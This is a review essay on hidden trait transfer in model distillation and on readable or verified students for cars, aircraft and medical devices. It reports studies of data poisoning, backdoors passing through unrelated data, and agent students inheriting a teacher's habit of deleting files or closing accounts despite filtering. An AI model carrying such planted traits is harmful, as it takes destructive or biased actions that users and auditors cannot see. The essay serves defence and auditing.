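Cloud and colleagues' results suggested that hidden transfer happens only between copies of one model, in which case it would matter little to a developer whose student is a different, smaller network. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba. However, traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

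Blank and colleagues found the same limit. They tested transfer in both directions between Qwen and OLMo, an openly published model family, for three animals. The largest gain was 1.3 percentage points, and in four of the six tests the student named the animal less often than before. Within the Qwen family, a 7-billion-parameter teacher raised the rate at which a student of the same model named cats from 2.0% to 67.7%. In students of other sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the rate changed by −3.7 to +0.7 points. This is the most reassuring result so far for small students trained by large teachers.

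Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect is even narrower. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is an efficient way to retrain a model by leaving its original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, whose size depends on a number called the rank. For a block of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Nief and colleagues found that hidden transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they retrained all the weights.

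In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that this was partly a result of how the earlier experiments set the learning rate. When they tuned it separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all retrained. But retraining all the weights also passed on the trait when there was far more data. Penalties that keep a student close to its original weights made the transfer stronger.

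Industrial distillation provides more data. Alpamayo 2 Super's training set had over a hundred times as many explanations as Feng and colleagues had number sequences. The two kinds of data are too different to compare directly, but relying on full retraining as a protection would be unwise.

Nief and colleagues also trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, using an opening instruction that told the student it was ChatGPT. The student later mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers with the same instruction, 13.0% with no instruction, and 0.9% with an instruction that it was Qwen. A safety test could therefore miss a trait if its opening instruction differs from the one used in training.

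### Transfer between different models

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) made the most systematic attempt to find out what a teacher and student must share for traits to pass between them. They used small models, mostly from the Pythia family, which includes versions with different starting weights or a different order of training data. They trained thousands of students on number sequences under many different settings and found some transfer in every condition.

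For every student of an animal-loving teacher, they also trained a control student with the same settings on numbers from an ordinary teacher. They counted a student as an "exceedance" if its probability of naming the animal was above the highest value that any control reached. As an invented example, suppose the highest control value is 3%. A student at 5% counts as an exceedance, but a student at 2.9% does not. If the matched control for the student at 5% is at 2%, that student's gain is three percentage points.

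| What teacher and student share | Share of students that were exceedances | Median gain among exceedances (points) | Largest gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same model (OLMo) | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Same starting weights, different data order (Pythia) | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights and data order (Pythia) | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
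| Different sizes (Pythia, 160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The medians describe only the students that beat every control, so the typical gain across all students of a different size from their teacher was smaller than 1.9 points. But students beat every control in 1,703 cases between models of different sizes, and chance would rarely have produced more than about 400. Transfer therefore does not strictly require shared starting weights, though transfer through numbers is usually far weaker without them. The strongest cases between different Pythia models often came after very long training that had also damaged the student's general use of language, and a developer would probably notice that damage.

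So Blank and colleagues' negative results and Tang and colleagues' positive ones are less contradictory than they look. A test on a few dozen students might easily miss a small effect that a test on thousands would detect. The effect is usually weak, but the largest gains in the table show that it isn't always.

The results were less reassuring for on-policy distillation, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities on text the student generated. Tang and colleagues found that transfer was not consistently stronger when teacher and student were built from the same model. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This was partly because the teacher gave some probability to animal names even where the text contained none, which exposed the preference to the student. Removing those names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer. But on-policy distillation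 is used for the extra information in the teacher's probabilities, and that information includes unwanted preferences.

Animal preferences are also very simple traits, a limitation that Cloud and colleagues acknowledged, according to Nature Asia. Abilities can transfer too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a model to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy, had it answer ordinary questions, and trained a copy of the original model on the answers. The copy got better at counting letters but remained far less accurate than the teacher. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control's 9.3%.

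### Unsafe habits in software agents

The evidence closest to a safety failure comes from agents, which are models that carry out tasks by giving commands to other software. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete files instead of archiving them and to close accounts instead of suspending them. They then gave it harmless tasks, such as writing reports, and threw out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained words such as "delete", "wipe" or "purge". They trained students on the remaining plans and tested them on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had broken the terms of service.

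| Model tested (8 billion parameters) | Chose a destructive action first, single step | Destroyed something, several steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The second row matters because training on short, decisive plans makes any student act more hastily. This accounts for about six points of the rise in the single-step test. The teacher's dangerous habits seem to explain the remaining gap of nearly 29 points.

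The students looked normal in other ways, scoring about as well as the original model on general tests and mostly obeying explicit orders not to destroy anything. The habit appeared when instructions left room for judgement, which is when engineers rely most on a model's judgement.

Dang and colleagues then had another language model check the cleaned data, which removed one plan out of 1,200. Students trained on the remaining plans were no safer. The earlier cleaning may even have helped pass on the habit. In the main experiment, it removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the student could have learned something from which tasks remained. This can't be the whole explanation, because the habit also passed between larger models whose data lost little in cleaning.

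The effect was uneven, with three students trained by the same recipe choosing the destructive action first in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials. Some of the habit also seemed to pass between model families. A Llama teacher raised the average rate in Qwen students from 16.2% to 25.5%, but this result is weak because one of the three students ended up well below the original model. In the several-step test, a 3-billion-parameter student of the 8-billion-parameter teacher destroyed something in 40.9% of trials, compared with 25.0% for the small model without that training. This effect is larger than Blank and colleagues' work on model sizes would suggest, perhaps because plans written in words pass on more of a teacher's behavior than numbers do.

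### Traits that someone plants

In these experiments the researchers deliberately gave the teacher its trait. An attacker could do the same and publish the resulting data. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) showed that text with no visible prejudice can make a model more prejudiced against a chosen social group. The data passed both a keyword filter and a check by a language model, and the students' general abilities barely changed.

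Some of their findings limit the risk. The effect was usually much stronger when the teacher and student came from the same model family. It was strongest when the training data were stories, weaker with code, and almost absent with mathematics, probably because a correct solution leaves little freedom in how to write it. The researchers also had to weaken the teacher's safety training first. Data from a teacher with its safety training intact reduced bias, while a control with neither a weakened teacher nor a prejudiced instruction left it almost unchanged.

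Cho and colleagues also tested a way to screen a dataset before training. For each example, consisting of a prompt *p* and a response *r*, they compute how much more likely the response becomes when a model is told to hold a suspected belief *s*:

*w* = log P(*r* | *p*, *s*) − log P(*r* | *p*)

They average this over the dataset and compare it with the averages for 20 harmless statements of the same form. An unusually high value suggests that the teacher held the belief. The screen caught 15 of 24 biased datasets and raised no false alarms on 12 neutral ones. With only 12 neutral datasets, even a true false-alarm rate of 22% would produce no false alarms about one time in 20. The method also works only if the developer already suspects the right belief and has a suitable model to score the data.

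A backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, would be harder to catch. The trigger could be a phrase or, in a car, perhaps a sticker on a road sign. *Beyond Owls* reports that backdoors can pass to a student through unrelated data. Dang and colleagues tried something similar with a teacher that was destructive only after a trigger phrase, but their students did not inherit the behaviour. They suspect they had trained it into the teacher too weakly, so whether agents can inherit backdoors this way remains an open question.

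A company that trains its own teacher on its own recordings is less exposed to outside attackers than one that downloads a teacher or buys generated data. Carmakers that distil a published model have this greater exposure, though none of these studies found a planted trait in any published driving model.

### What this means for cars, aircraft and medical devices

Copying a teacher's structure or weights can make distillation work better. Stanton and colleagues got a student to agree almost perfectly with its teacher only when the student started close to the teacher's final weights. Cloud and colleagues' theorem also relies on a shared starting point. This suggests that techniques that make a student match its teacher more closely also make it more likely to inherit hidden traits, though no one has measured this in a driving model.

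Waymo says that its onboard model has the same general structure as its Foundation Model, but the company has not said whether the two share any weights. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that sharing weights matters. Copies of the same model passed on a great deal, but Pythia models with the same structure and different starting weights passed on little, with median gains of one or two points even among the exceedances. A smaller student can't begin as an exact copy of a larger teacher, but a developer can make the student by removing some of the teacher's layers and keeping the weights in the rest. If Waymo does this, the risk of hidden transfer is probably higher than if it trains the student from scratch. The same applies to Waymo's driver and critic, and the critic would be unlikely to flag a trait that both inherited.

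It isn't obvious what a hidden trait would look like in a driving model that only produces paths, since it can't express a favourite animal. The closest parallel to the deletion experiment would be a teacher that passes cyclists too closely. The developer might notice this, remove every scene with a cyclist from the training data, and have the teacher label only the remaining scenes. No published experiment has tested whether a student trained on those labels would still pass cyclists too closely.

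The transfer of hidden traits is largely untested in networks that turn camera images into steering commands. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues wrote in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (November 2026) that earlier studies covered only language models. They trained the language part of a vision-language model on numbers from teachers with various preferences, and in 53 of 56 students the internal representation of unrelated images shifted toward the teacher's favourite thing. This suggests that a text-based teacher could alter how a model like Alpamayo interprets a scene. But the average shift for animals and colours was only about 5% of the distance between images of the favourite and images of other things, and the study didn't test the students' decisions.

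Cloud and colleagues found the effect in a simple image classifier. The student learned to recognise handwritten digits without seeing a digit or the teacher's scores for any digit. According to Blank and colleagues, it learned only from three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning, and it got more than half of the test digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. So the effect doesn't depend on language, but the student did start with the same weights as its teacher. A small control network trained from scratch would not start with its teacher's weights.

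Decision trees are largely untested too. A tree has no weights that training adjusts in small steps, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It will still copy any mistakes in the teacher's labels, and it might pick up a signal carried by simple frequencies. When Tang and colleagues replaced a Pythia teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained. But a tree that outputs only "climb" or "descend" has few ways to express a trait from outside its task, and engineers can read its rules to look for one.

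### Defences

Filtering the data is worth doing to remove visible errors, but it is a poor defence against hidden traits, which still passed to the student after filtering in nearly every setting described here.

Choosing a student with a different base model from the teacher's takes little effort and is probably the most useful single precaution when the student learns from the teacher's final answers. It gives less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, and none against biased labels. It may also reduce performance if the student would otherwise have started from part of the teacher. A developer who needs that performance can still measure the effect of the shared base by training two students on the same data, one related to the teacher and one not, and comparing their behavior in ambiguous situations.

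Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student for traits in situations where several actions are acceptable. Testing the teacher alone isn't enough, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences could pass them on to quite different degrees, depending on how the teachers' training documents had expressed the preference.

The details of the tests matter as well:

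- The developer has to test the exact student that will go into the product, because Dang and colleagues' supposedly equivalent students differed so widely.
- Tests should reproduce the conditions of training as well as those of use, because a trait can disappear when the opening instruction changes.
- Direct questions can miss a trait. Feng and colleagues had students that didn't name the animal as their favourite but mentioned it in everyday answers.
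- Tests should cover related traits too. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference similar to the teacher's but not identical to it.

Behavioural tests detect only the traits that someone thought to test for. Amjith and colleagues partly address this with a method they call a weight lens, which translates the difference between a student's weights and the original model's into words. It identified the trait of nearly every student, including traits that had no visible effect on the pictures the model helped to generate. The method needs the original model for comparison and a vocabulary to translate into, so it wouldn't work directly on a control network that outputs only steering angles.

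Real recordings that no model chose or labelled can't carry a teacher's hidden traits. KE:SAI's small driving model had no large driving model as its teacher, so it avoids the problem almost completely. Human drivers have bad habits too, but an engineer can see them in the recordings. If a developer needs a teacher, it makes sense to use it mainly for the rare situations that real data doesn't cover.

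It is less clear that adding real data to a teacher's data dilutes a hidden trait. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, a few hundred distinct passages, reused many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 passages did. None of these studies tested whether a final round of training on clean recordings removes a trait the student has already acquired. A developer could test this in a fairly small experiment by planting a harmless trait in a teacher, distilling the teacher into a student, and testing the student before and after that final round.

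## Turning a large model's knowledge into rules people can read

An auditor looking for a hidden behavior in a neural network has to guess what to test for. If the student is instead a small decision tree, a checklist or a page of code, a person can read all of it. Its simple structure usually makes proof and exhaustive testing easier too, so this kind of student is the easiest to audit. The large model helps write the rules but is not part of the deployed product. However, some tasks may have no readable rule that is accurate enough.

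### Readable models or added explanations

Many developers add an explanation to an opaque model, but Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that they should build readable models instead. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that approximates the original. It can't match the original everywhere, or the developer could use it instead. If the two agree 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which ones are.

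A simple model may rely on different factors from the model it imitates, even when their outputs agree. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The simple model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. Explanations in words can also be unreliable. Singh, Inala and colleagues warn in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) that language models often make up their explanations, especially when they write them after giving the answer.

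Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table, she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, which predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if any of these is true:

- the person is a man aged 18 to 20;
- the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences;
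- the person has more than three previous offences.

On data from one Florida county, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error. But COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin notes that it would probably be readable otherwise. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about large neural networks.

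The main objection is that some tasks have no accurate readable model. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, where "readable" is harder to define, although she thinks developers can build some readable structure into vision models. She had not found a high-stakes task that needed a fully opaque model, but her experience was in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the problems are different from finding a pedestrian in a camera image. Her proposed rule for certain high-stakes decisions allows for such tasks, since it would forbid an opaque model only when a readable one performs equally well.

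### How VIPER extracts a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, showed how to turn a neural network that controls something into a decision tree. The tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing an input with a threshold, until it reaches a leaf that gives an action. Their method, VIPER, builds on DAgger:

1. Run the controller and record the situations it reaches. The teacher is in control in the first round, and the latest tree in every later round.
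2. Have the teacher label each situation with the action it would take, and add the results to the dataset.
3. Draw a training set from the whole dataset, picking a situation more often if a wrong action there would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree to this training set.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in validation.

The weight in step 3 is:

*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*)

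*V*(*s*) is the total future reward the teacher predicts from situation *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total it predicts if it first takes action *a* and then continues as usual. Suppose a driving teacher predicts a reward of 100 in two situations. On an empty road, the worst action would lower this to 99, so the weight is the difference, 1. Beside a cyclist, the worst action would lower it to 20, so the weight is 80, and this situation appears 80 times as often in the training set as the empty road. This weighting helps with rare dangerous situations, but only if they are in the dataset and the teacher's predictions reflect the danger.

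The weighting also makes trees smaller. To play the Atari game Pong perfectly, a VIPER tree needed 769 nodes (questions and leaves), compared with 7,967 for a tree trained with plain DAgger. Bastani and colleagues proved a better error bound for the weighted method than for DAgger, but the proof requires a kind of loss function that decision trees don't have, so for trees VIPER is a well-motivated heuristic without that guarantee.

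| Task | Tree size | Tree's score | Teacher's score | What they proved about the tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | 3 nodes | 200 (perfect) | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps, under simplified physics |
| Toy Pong (one paddle and a wall) | 31 nodes | 250 (perfect) | 250 | It never loses, after a repair |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | 21 (perfect) | 21 | How far the inputs can change without changing the action, in five situations |
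| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

The toy Pong result best shows the benefit of a readable student. The tree played perfectly in tests, but an automatic proof tool found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The neural teacher didn't make this mistake, so the extraction had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues examined the tree, found the region where it chose a clearly bad action, and added one question at the top to handle it. The tool then took less than five seconds to prove that the repaired tree never loses. Retraining a neural network to fix the same fault might have changed its behaviour elsewhere.

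A tree can also inherit a weakness from its teacher that the score doesn't measure. In a second cart-pole test, the neural teacher and its tree both kept the pole from falling but didn't reliably bring it back to upright, so neither was stable. Bastani and colleagues solved this by switching to a teacher from classical control theory. They proved that the three-node tree trained from this teacher was stable within a small range of starting positions.

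These tasks are far simpler than driving. The cart-pole tree has four inputs and the Atari tree has seven, and none of the teachers was a large model. The Atari teacher took the screen image as input, while its tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers. Another program had to extract those numbers from the image, and the proof that the tree never loses doesn't cover that program's errors. The proof also required an exact description of how the ball moves, and no such description is available for how other road users move.

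### Why a copied tree may not be the best tree

A tree that copies a teacher can be much worse than another tree of the same size. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, compared VIPER with a method that uses no teacher and searches directly for the tree that earns the most reward. They allowed at most three questions in a row, and so at most eight leaves. VIPER had a perfect teacher in every task, so a bad teacher can't explain its losses. In this selection from their 13 tasks, 0 is the score of random actions and 1 is the best possible score with no size limit:

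| Task | VIPER | Direct search (two hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Crossing a frozen lake, 12 × 12 squares | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger hunting an antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Direct search did at least as well as VIPER in 11 of the 13 tasks. In the frozen lake task, the agent must reach a goal without slipping into a hole. The perfect teacher often travelled through the right-hand side of the lake, by a route too complicated for a tree with eight leaves to reproduce. The VIPER tree used some of its leaves to copy the teacher there, although it never went that way, and it fell into holes on the left. The same could happen in driving, where the best simple driver may need to slow down where an expert would steer around the problem.

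Direct search needs a complete list of situations and the probability of moving between them. The largest task had only 2,424 situations, yet the search needed more than two hours to match VIPER. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) offers a compromise that works with ordinary reinforcement learning. A neural network learns the task, but before each action it has to test inputs against thresholds, such as whether the speed is above some value, and each test incurs a small penalty. Because the network can act only on the results of these tests, it corresponds exactly to a decision tree once trained, so the developer can keep the tree and discard the network. A large model could still help by supplying the simulator or the rewards.

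### Using a language model only during fitting

Language is harder to reduce to rules because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) presents two methods that use a language model to fit a text classifier people can read. The classifier then runs without the language model.

The first, Aug-GAM, produces an additive model, which assigns a number to every phrase in a text and adds them up:

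score = β + Σᵢ *w* · φ(phraseᵢ)

Here φ is the language model's representation of a phrase as a list of numbers, and *w* is a single set of weights fitted to labelled examples. After training, *w* · φ is one number for each phrase, so the developer can store these numbers in a table and delete the language model. In a model of film reviews, "not very" has a negative number and "without resorting" has a positive one. The representations help most with rare phrases. In a set of financial news sentences, 91% of three-word phrases occurred only once.

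The second method, Aug-Tree, builds a decision tree that tests whether certain phrases appear in the text. A standard algorithm picks the first phrase for each test, such as "fell". GPT-3 then generates 100 similar phrases, and the program drops any that make the test less useful on the training data. The finished test might also look for "slipped" or "plunged".

| Test | Same kind of model without a language model | Aug-GAM | BERT |
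| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tone of financial news | 85.0% | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 75.0% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 82.8% | 86.9% | 92.4% |
| Emotion in tweets | 89.0% | 89.5% | 93.6% |

BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, supplied Aug-GAM's representations, so the last two columns show roughly what was lost by making the model readable. The gap is four to six percentage points, which on financial news meant that Aug-GAM made more than three times as many errors as BERT.

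### Coding models that write the rules

By 2026, language models could write the rules themselves. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, introduced a system called CLIPPER in October. It builds a classifier one rule at a time:

1. Draw up to 100 labelled examples, favouring those that the existing rules don't explain.
2. Ask a coding model to write one rule as a short Python function.
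3. Test the rule on all the training data and reject it if it doesn't help.
4. Give the rule a weight, update the importance of each example, and repeat.

A rule's weight is α = ½ ln(*p*/*q*), apart from a small correction that avoids division by zero, where *p* and *q* are the shares of the total importance held by the positive and negative examples the rule matches. If *p* is 20% and *q* is 5%, the weight is 0.69. To classify a new case, ordinary code adds the weights of the matching rules to a default value and checks whether the total is positive. The median number of rules per classifier was between 4.5 and 13.5, depending on the settings.

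Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on eight data tables, covering subjects including strokes, loan repayment, reoffending and drinking water, and on five text datasets for detecting spam or sentiment. The best of the 12 earlier readable methods they tried was SLIPPER, which follows the same procedure as CLIPPER but finds each rule by mechanical search.

| Test | Training examples | CLIPPER's error | SLIPPER's error |
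| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tables, 100 examples per rule for both | 1,200 | 22.5% | 23.4% |
| Tables, SLIPPER uses all examples and CLIPPER can query totals | 2,000 | 22.2% | 21.3% |
| Text | 50 | 29.3% | 34.2% |
| Text | 750 | 16.4% | 26.0% |

The coding model's advantage comes partly from knowing what the data mean. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names in the tables with meaningless labels, the average error with 250 training examples rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. With enough data, mechanical search can find the same patterns without that knowledge, so a coding model is most useful when examples are scarce, as they are for rare failures.

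Most runs used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive model, and switching to any of five others changed the error by at most about 1.5 percentage points. Writing the rules one at a time made a larger difference. The error was 22.4% with this procedure and 24.8% when the model had to write the whole classifier at once from 1,200 training examples. The study mainly compares its method with other readable ones, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a developer loses by avoiding an opaque model.

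### Control programs

Language models can also write programs that control a machine. In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write short Python programs for two simulated tasks. They ran each program, showed the model the code, the score and pictures of what the program had done, and asked for an improved version. They kept the 16 best programs at each stage and made 2,000 requests to the model in all. The final programs performed about as well as neural networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

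One task, landing a spacecraft, has only eight inputs. In the other, a racing game, the program receives a 96 × 96 colour image, so readable code can sometimes work from pixels. But the game shows a plain grey track on green grass from above, and a few lines of code can find the road by its colour, which they couldn't do on a real street.

In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), evolved programs earned less reward on average than neural networks but were more reliable on the safety measures, a trade-off that may suit safety-critical systems.

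### Clinical checklists

Doctors already rely on readable scores. They add up points for a few measurements and treat the patient as high-risk if the total is above a threshold. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) uses GPT-5 to design new scores. GPT-5 proposes rules from a description of the data and summary statistics, without access to individual patients' records. Ordinary code tests each rule and discards those that predict poorly or duplicate another. GPT-5 then rejects rules that make no clinical sense and suggests combinations of the rest. Finally, the code selects the best combination and sets the threshold.

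One resulting checklist identifies people with cystic fibrosis who are at high risk of dying. Each true statement scores one point, and two points mean high risk:

- lung function has fallen at least 15% from its best in five years;
- lung function is at most 50% of the predicted value;
- lung function is at most 30% of the predicted value;
- the patient has had at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home.

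A doctor can see that anyone with lung function of 30% or less is high-risk, because two of the statements are then true. This rule nearly matches an existing guideline based on a 30% threshold, and the other statements identify further patients. When Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues trained a checklist on British patients and tested it on Canadian ones, it separated high-risk from low-risk patients better than the existing guidelines.

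Across eight hospital prediction tasks, the checklists had an average AUC of 71%. Two earlier methods for building point scores reached 68% and 66%, and ordinary decision trees, which are harder to use at the bedside, reached 73%. When the language model wrote checklists without the data checks, the average fell to 59%. So the language model's medical knowledge was useful mainly as a source of candidates to test against the data.

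Asking a language model to score each patient directly is riskier. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) describes 44,000 simulations in which language models estimated the risk that a patient would need hospital care. Adding clinically irrelevant details changed the scores significantly in nearly all settings. Such details can't change the score from a fixed checklist, because it has no place to enter them.

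But somebody still has to fill in the checklist. If a language model does this from a doctor's notes, the deployed system still depends on a language model, which can introduce errors before the readable rule is applied. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) describes a particularly dangerous error, treating anything the notes don't mention as normal. For example, the HEART score for chest pain counts 0 to 3 points as low risk and 4 to 6 as moderate. If the notes support 3 points but omit an item worth up to 2, the true score could be from 3 to 5. The safe response is to ask about the missing item, since the answer could change the patient's risk category.

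### Which parts of a system can be readable

Readable rules work best with a few inputs that mean something to a person, such as blood pressure, speed or the distance to another aircraft. An insulin pump's dosing rule or a car's final braking decision could take this form. The methods fail on raw camera images of a street, because no single pixel means anything alone, and they lose accuracy on language.

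A developer can split such a system, using a neural network to detect objects and a readable rule to decide what to do about them. This makes the decision auditable but leaves the network as the likely weak point. If the network misses a pedestrian, the car won't brake for them, even if the braking rule is perfect. The split also discards information. A rule that receives only "pedestrian, 12 metres, standing still" can't account for the fact that the pedestrian is looking at a phone and about to step out.

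### When a tree is too large to read

A decision tree can be too large for a person to read. The half-cheetah tree has 9,757 nodes, of which 4,879 are leaves if every question has two answers. At one minute per leaf, reading it would take about 81 hours. Vos and Verwer describe even a tree with 68 questions as very complex for people to understand, and a tree with seven questions performed equally well on the same task.

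A large tree still has some advantages over a neural network. An investigator can trace a single bad decision through it, since reaching any leaf of a well-balanced tree with 4,879 leaves takes only about 13 tests. A proof tool can also check trees that are too large for a person to check. In each of the five Atari Pong situations, Bastani and colleagues calculated the safe range of inputs for their 769-node tree in under three seconds. The same check on a neural network took between 12 and 649 seconds in four situations and hadn't finished after an hour in the fifth.

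Additive models have a similar problem. A person can check the number that Aug-GAM assigns to any phrase and see exactly why it classified a text as it did. But the table may contain more than 100,000 phrases, so a reviewer could easily miss a strange number for a rare phrase.

### Bias in readable rules

Rules that are short and clear can still be unfair. A tree copies any bias in its teacher's labels, and a language model that proposes rules can add its own biases. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues warn that their checklists may reflect historical biases and that their method doesn't enforce equal treatment of different groups. They also note that the method can miss a useful pattern if the language model never proposes it. Reading the finished checklist won't reveal what was missed.

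Rudin argues that bias is much easier to detect and debate in a readable model. The first of her three rules for predicting arrest applies only to men, and anyone who reads it can ask whether that is acceptable. An opaque model might treat young men the same way without anyone noticing.

Some biases are harder to see because the rule uses a substitute for the sensitive characteristic. The number of previous arrests depends partly on where the police patrol, so a rule that counts arrests can disadvantage a neighbourhood without naming it. Similarly, a hypothetical driving rule that ignores slow objects less than a metre tall might look like a sensible way to avoid braking for litter, and a reader could miss that it also covers small children. Developers therefore still need to measure a readable model's errors by group. If they find a difference, they can usually identify the rule that causes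 it and change that rule alone.

A developer could build on Kumar and colleagues' experiment with meaningless labels by having the coding model write one set of rules with the real column names and another without them. Rules that appear only with the real names probably come partly from the model's prior beliefs, and an expert could check those rules first.

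## Proving properties of a small network

A neural network that nobody can interpret may still be small enough for formal verification, in which a program proves that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a range. The best-studied example is ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. It is an unusually favourable case because its teacher was not an opaque large model but a table of numbers in which engineers could look up the answer to any listed situation.

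### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS X is the planned successor to TCAS II, the system that now tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The version for drones, ACAS Xu, also recommends turns. Once a second, it takes in the other aircraft's distance, bearing and heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until the two reach the same altitude, and its previous advice. It then advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that there is no conflict.

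Engineers computed the advice in advance with dynamic programming, which calculates the best action in each situation from the situations that could follow it. This produced a table that scored each of the five options in 120 million situations. The table took up more than two gigabytes, even after the engineers had reduced it by a factor of 180. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, wanted a replacement under 120 megabytes that would run on existing certified hardware.

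Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It had about 600,000 parameters, took up 2.4 megabytes, and gave the same advice as the table in 98% of situations. A decision tree would have been easier to follow, but even trees of up to 100 megabytes gave different advice from the table more than 6% of the time. The network was 50 times slower than looking up the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks of about 11,000 parameters each. Each handled one combination of previous advice and time to reach the same altitude. Together they took up about as much space as the single network and ran slightly faster than the table.

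An ordinary loss function was a poor choice for this student because in many situations the two best options have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can turn "left" into "right". An early network trained this way reproduced only 72% to 74% of the table's turn advice. Julian and colleagues then penalised errors more heavily if they could change which option came first, and the figure rose to between 90% and 94%.

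The main safety measure was the rate of near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, about the same as the 1.47 for the table they were trained on. The networks reversed their advice a little more often than the table did.

### How a proof works

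A property has two parts, a range of inputs and a condition on the output. One property for ACAS Xu is that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the network must advise a turn. In general form:

for every input *x* in the range *P*, the output *f*(*x*) satisfies the condition *R*

A verification tool tries to prove this or to find a counterexample, an input in the range for which the condition fails. If it can do neither in the time allowed, the question stays open.

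A made-up network with two neurons shows the usual method. The input *x* lies between 0 and 1, and the network computes:

*a* = max(0, *x* − 0.5), *b* = max(0, 0.5 − *x*), output = *a* + *b*

Suppose the output must never exceed 0.6. The tool first calculates limits for each neuron separately. Neither can exceed 0.5, so the output can't exceed 1, which is too loose a limit to prove the property. The tool then splits the input range in the middle. In the lower half *a* is always 0 and *b* is at most 0.5, so the output is at most 0.5. The upper half is the mirror image, so the same limit holds there and the proof is complete. If the required limit had been 0.4, the tool would have found a counterexample at *x* = 0, where the output is 0.5.

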